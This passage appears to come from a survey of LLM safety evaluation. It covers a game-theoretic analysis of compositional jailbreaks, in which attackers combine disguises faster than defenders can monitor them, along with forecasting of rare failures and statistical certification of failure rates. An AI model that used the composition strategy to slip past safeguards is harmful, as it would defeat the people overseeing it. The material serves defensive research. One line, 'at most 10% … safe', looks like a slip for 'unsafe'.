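Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, analysed this contest mathematically. An attacker with a harmful aim chooses a combination of disguises, and a defender divides a limited budget among the possible combinations. In the most pessimistic version, protection against one combination gives no protection against any other. If there is a single harmful aim, the attacker's success rate is then

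1 − *c* / *N*

where *N* is the number of combinations and *c* is the number that the defender could afford to protect fully. Suppose that there are 20 disguises and the defender can afford to protect ten combinations. The attacker succeeds 50% of the time with single disguises, 95% with pairs (of which there are 190) and 99% with groups of three (1,140). The conference version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, draws the general conclusion that attackers can often create far more combinations than defenders can realistically monitor.

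The result depends heavily on the assumption that protecting one combination does not protect the others. If it protected all of them, a budget for one would stop every attack in the example. In the training experiments described earlier, practice on some combinations helped against others but did not stop all of them. The simple version of the game also counts every undetected request as a complete success, although adding more disguises can make the answer less useful to the attacker.

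Rare failures matter even without an attacker, because a popular model receives so many requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query produces a harmful behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, so they are not a guarantee against someone who invents a new combination.

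### Certifying combinations directly

Statistical certification does not need the missing rule because it samples the combinations themselves. The evaluator defines a distribution of prompts, either by listing them with a probability for each or by specifying a procedure that generates them. The evaluator then draws prompts independently, counts the failures and calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate. Many researchers use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for counts of this kind. For example, three failures in 300 trials give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

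In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created a programming language for describing such distributions. In one application, they tested Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, on driving scenes. For scenes that combined a right turn with rain, they certified with 95% confidence that at most 10% of its responses were safe. They didn't need a theory of how turning and rain interact, because every sampled scene contained both. The result applies only to scenes generated in the same way, and 95% confidence means that the procedure gives a correct interval in at least 95% of repeated samples.

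A certificate for a wide distribution gives little information about the rare combinations within it, for the same reason that a low failure rate on A gives little information about A with a rare B. An evaluator who cares about a rare combination has to sample it separately, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with right turns in rain.

Other certificates cover only a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. When that probability is tiny, ordinary sampling often finds no harmful response, so the lower limit is zero. The paper's method searches first among the continuations that seem most likely to become harmful, so it can establish that a prompt carries some risk even when harmful responses are extremely rare. The certificate does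 not cover the same request in different words.

*BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits for each prompt, then samples 300 prompts to draw conclusions about the distribution. In a privacy test, a prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models.

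All these guarantees depend on correct grading. If a grader detects only 80% of harmful responses, an upper limit of 1% on the detected failure rate becomes 1.25% for the actual rate. Researchers can certify the grader as well, but *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) explains that each certificate applies only to one distribution of prompts and responses. Evaluators have to recalculate the certificate with newly labelled samples if the responses come from a different model.

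A safety certificate for a whole conversation can be built from guarantees about each response, but those guarantees require more than tests of isolated messages. If a model responds safely to each message with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before it, a conversation of 20 messages is safe throughout with a probability of at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 messages, the guarantee falls to about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this bound by making further assumptions about how conversations move between similar states and how the model's margin of safety changes. Even the simpler bound requires the 99% to hold after every possible history, which a test that sends each message in a fresh conversation cannot establish.
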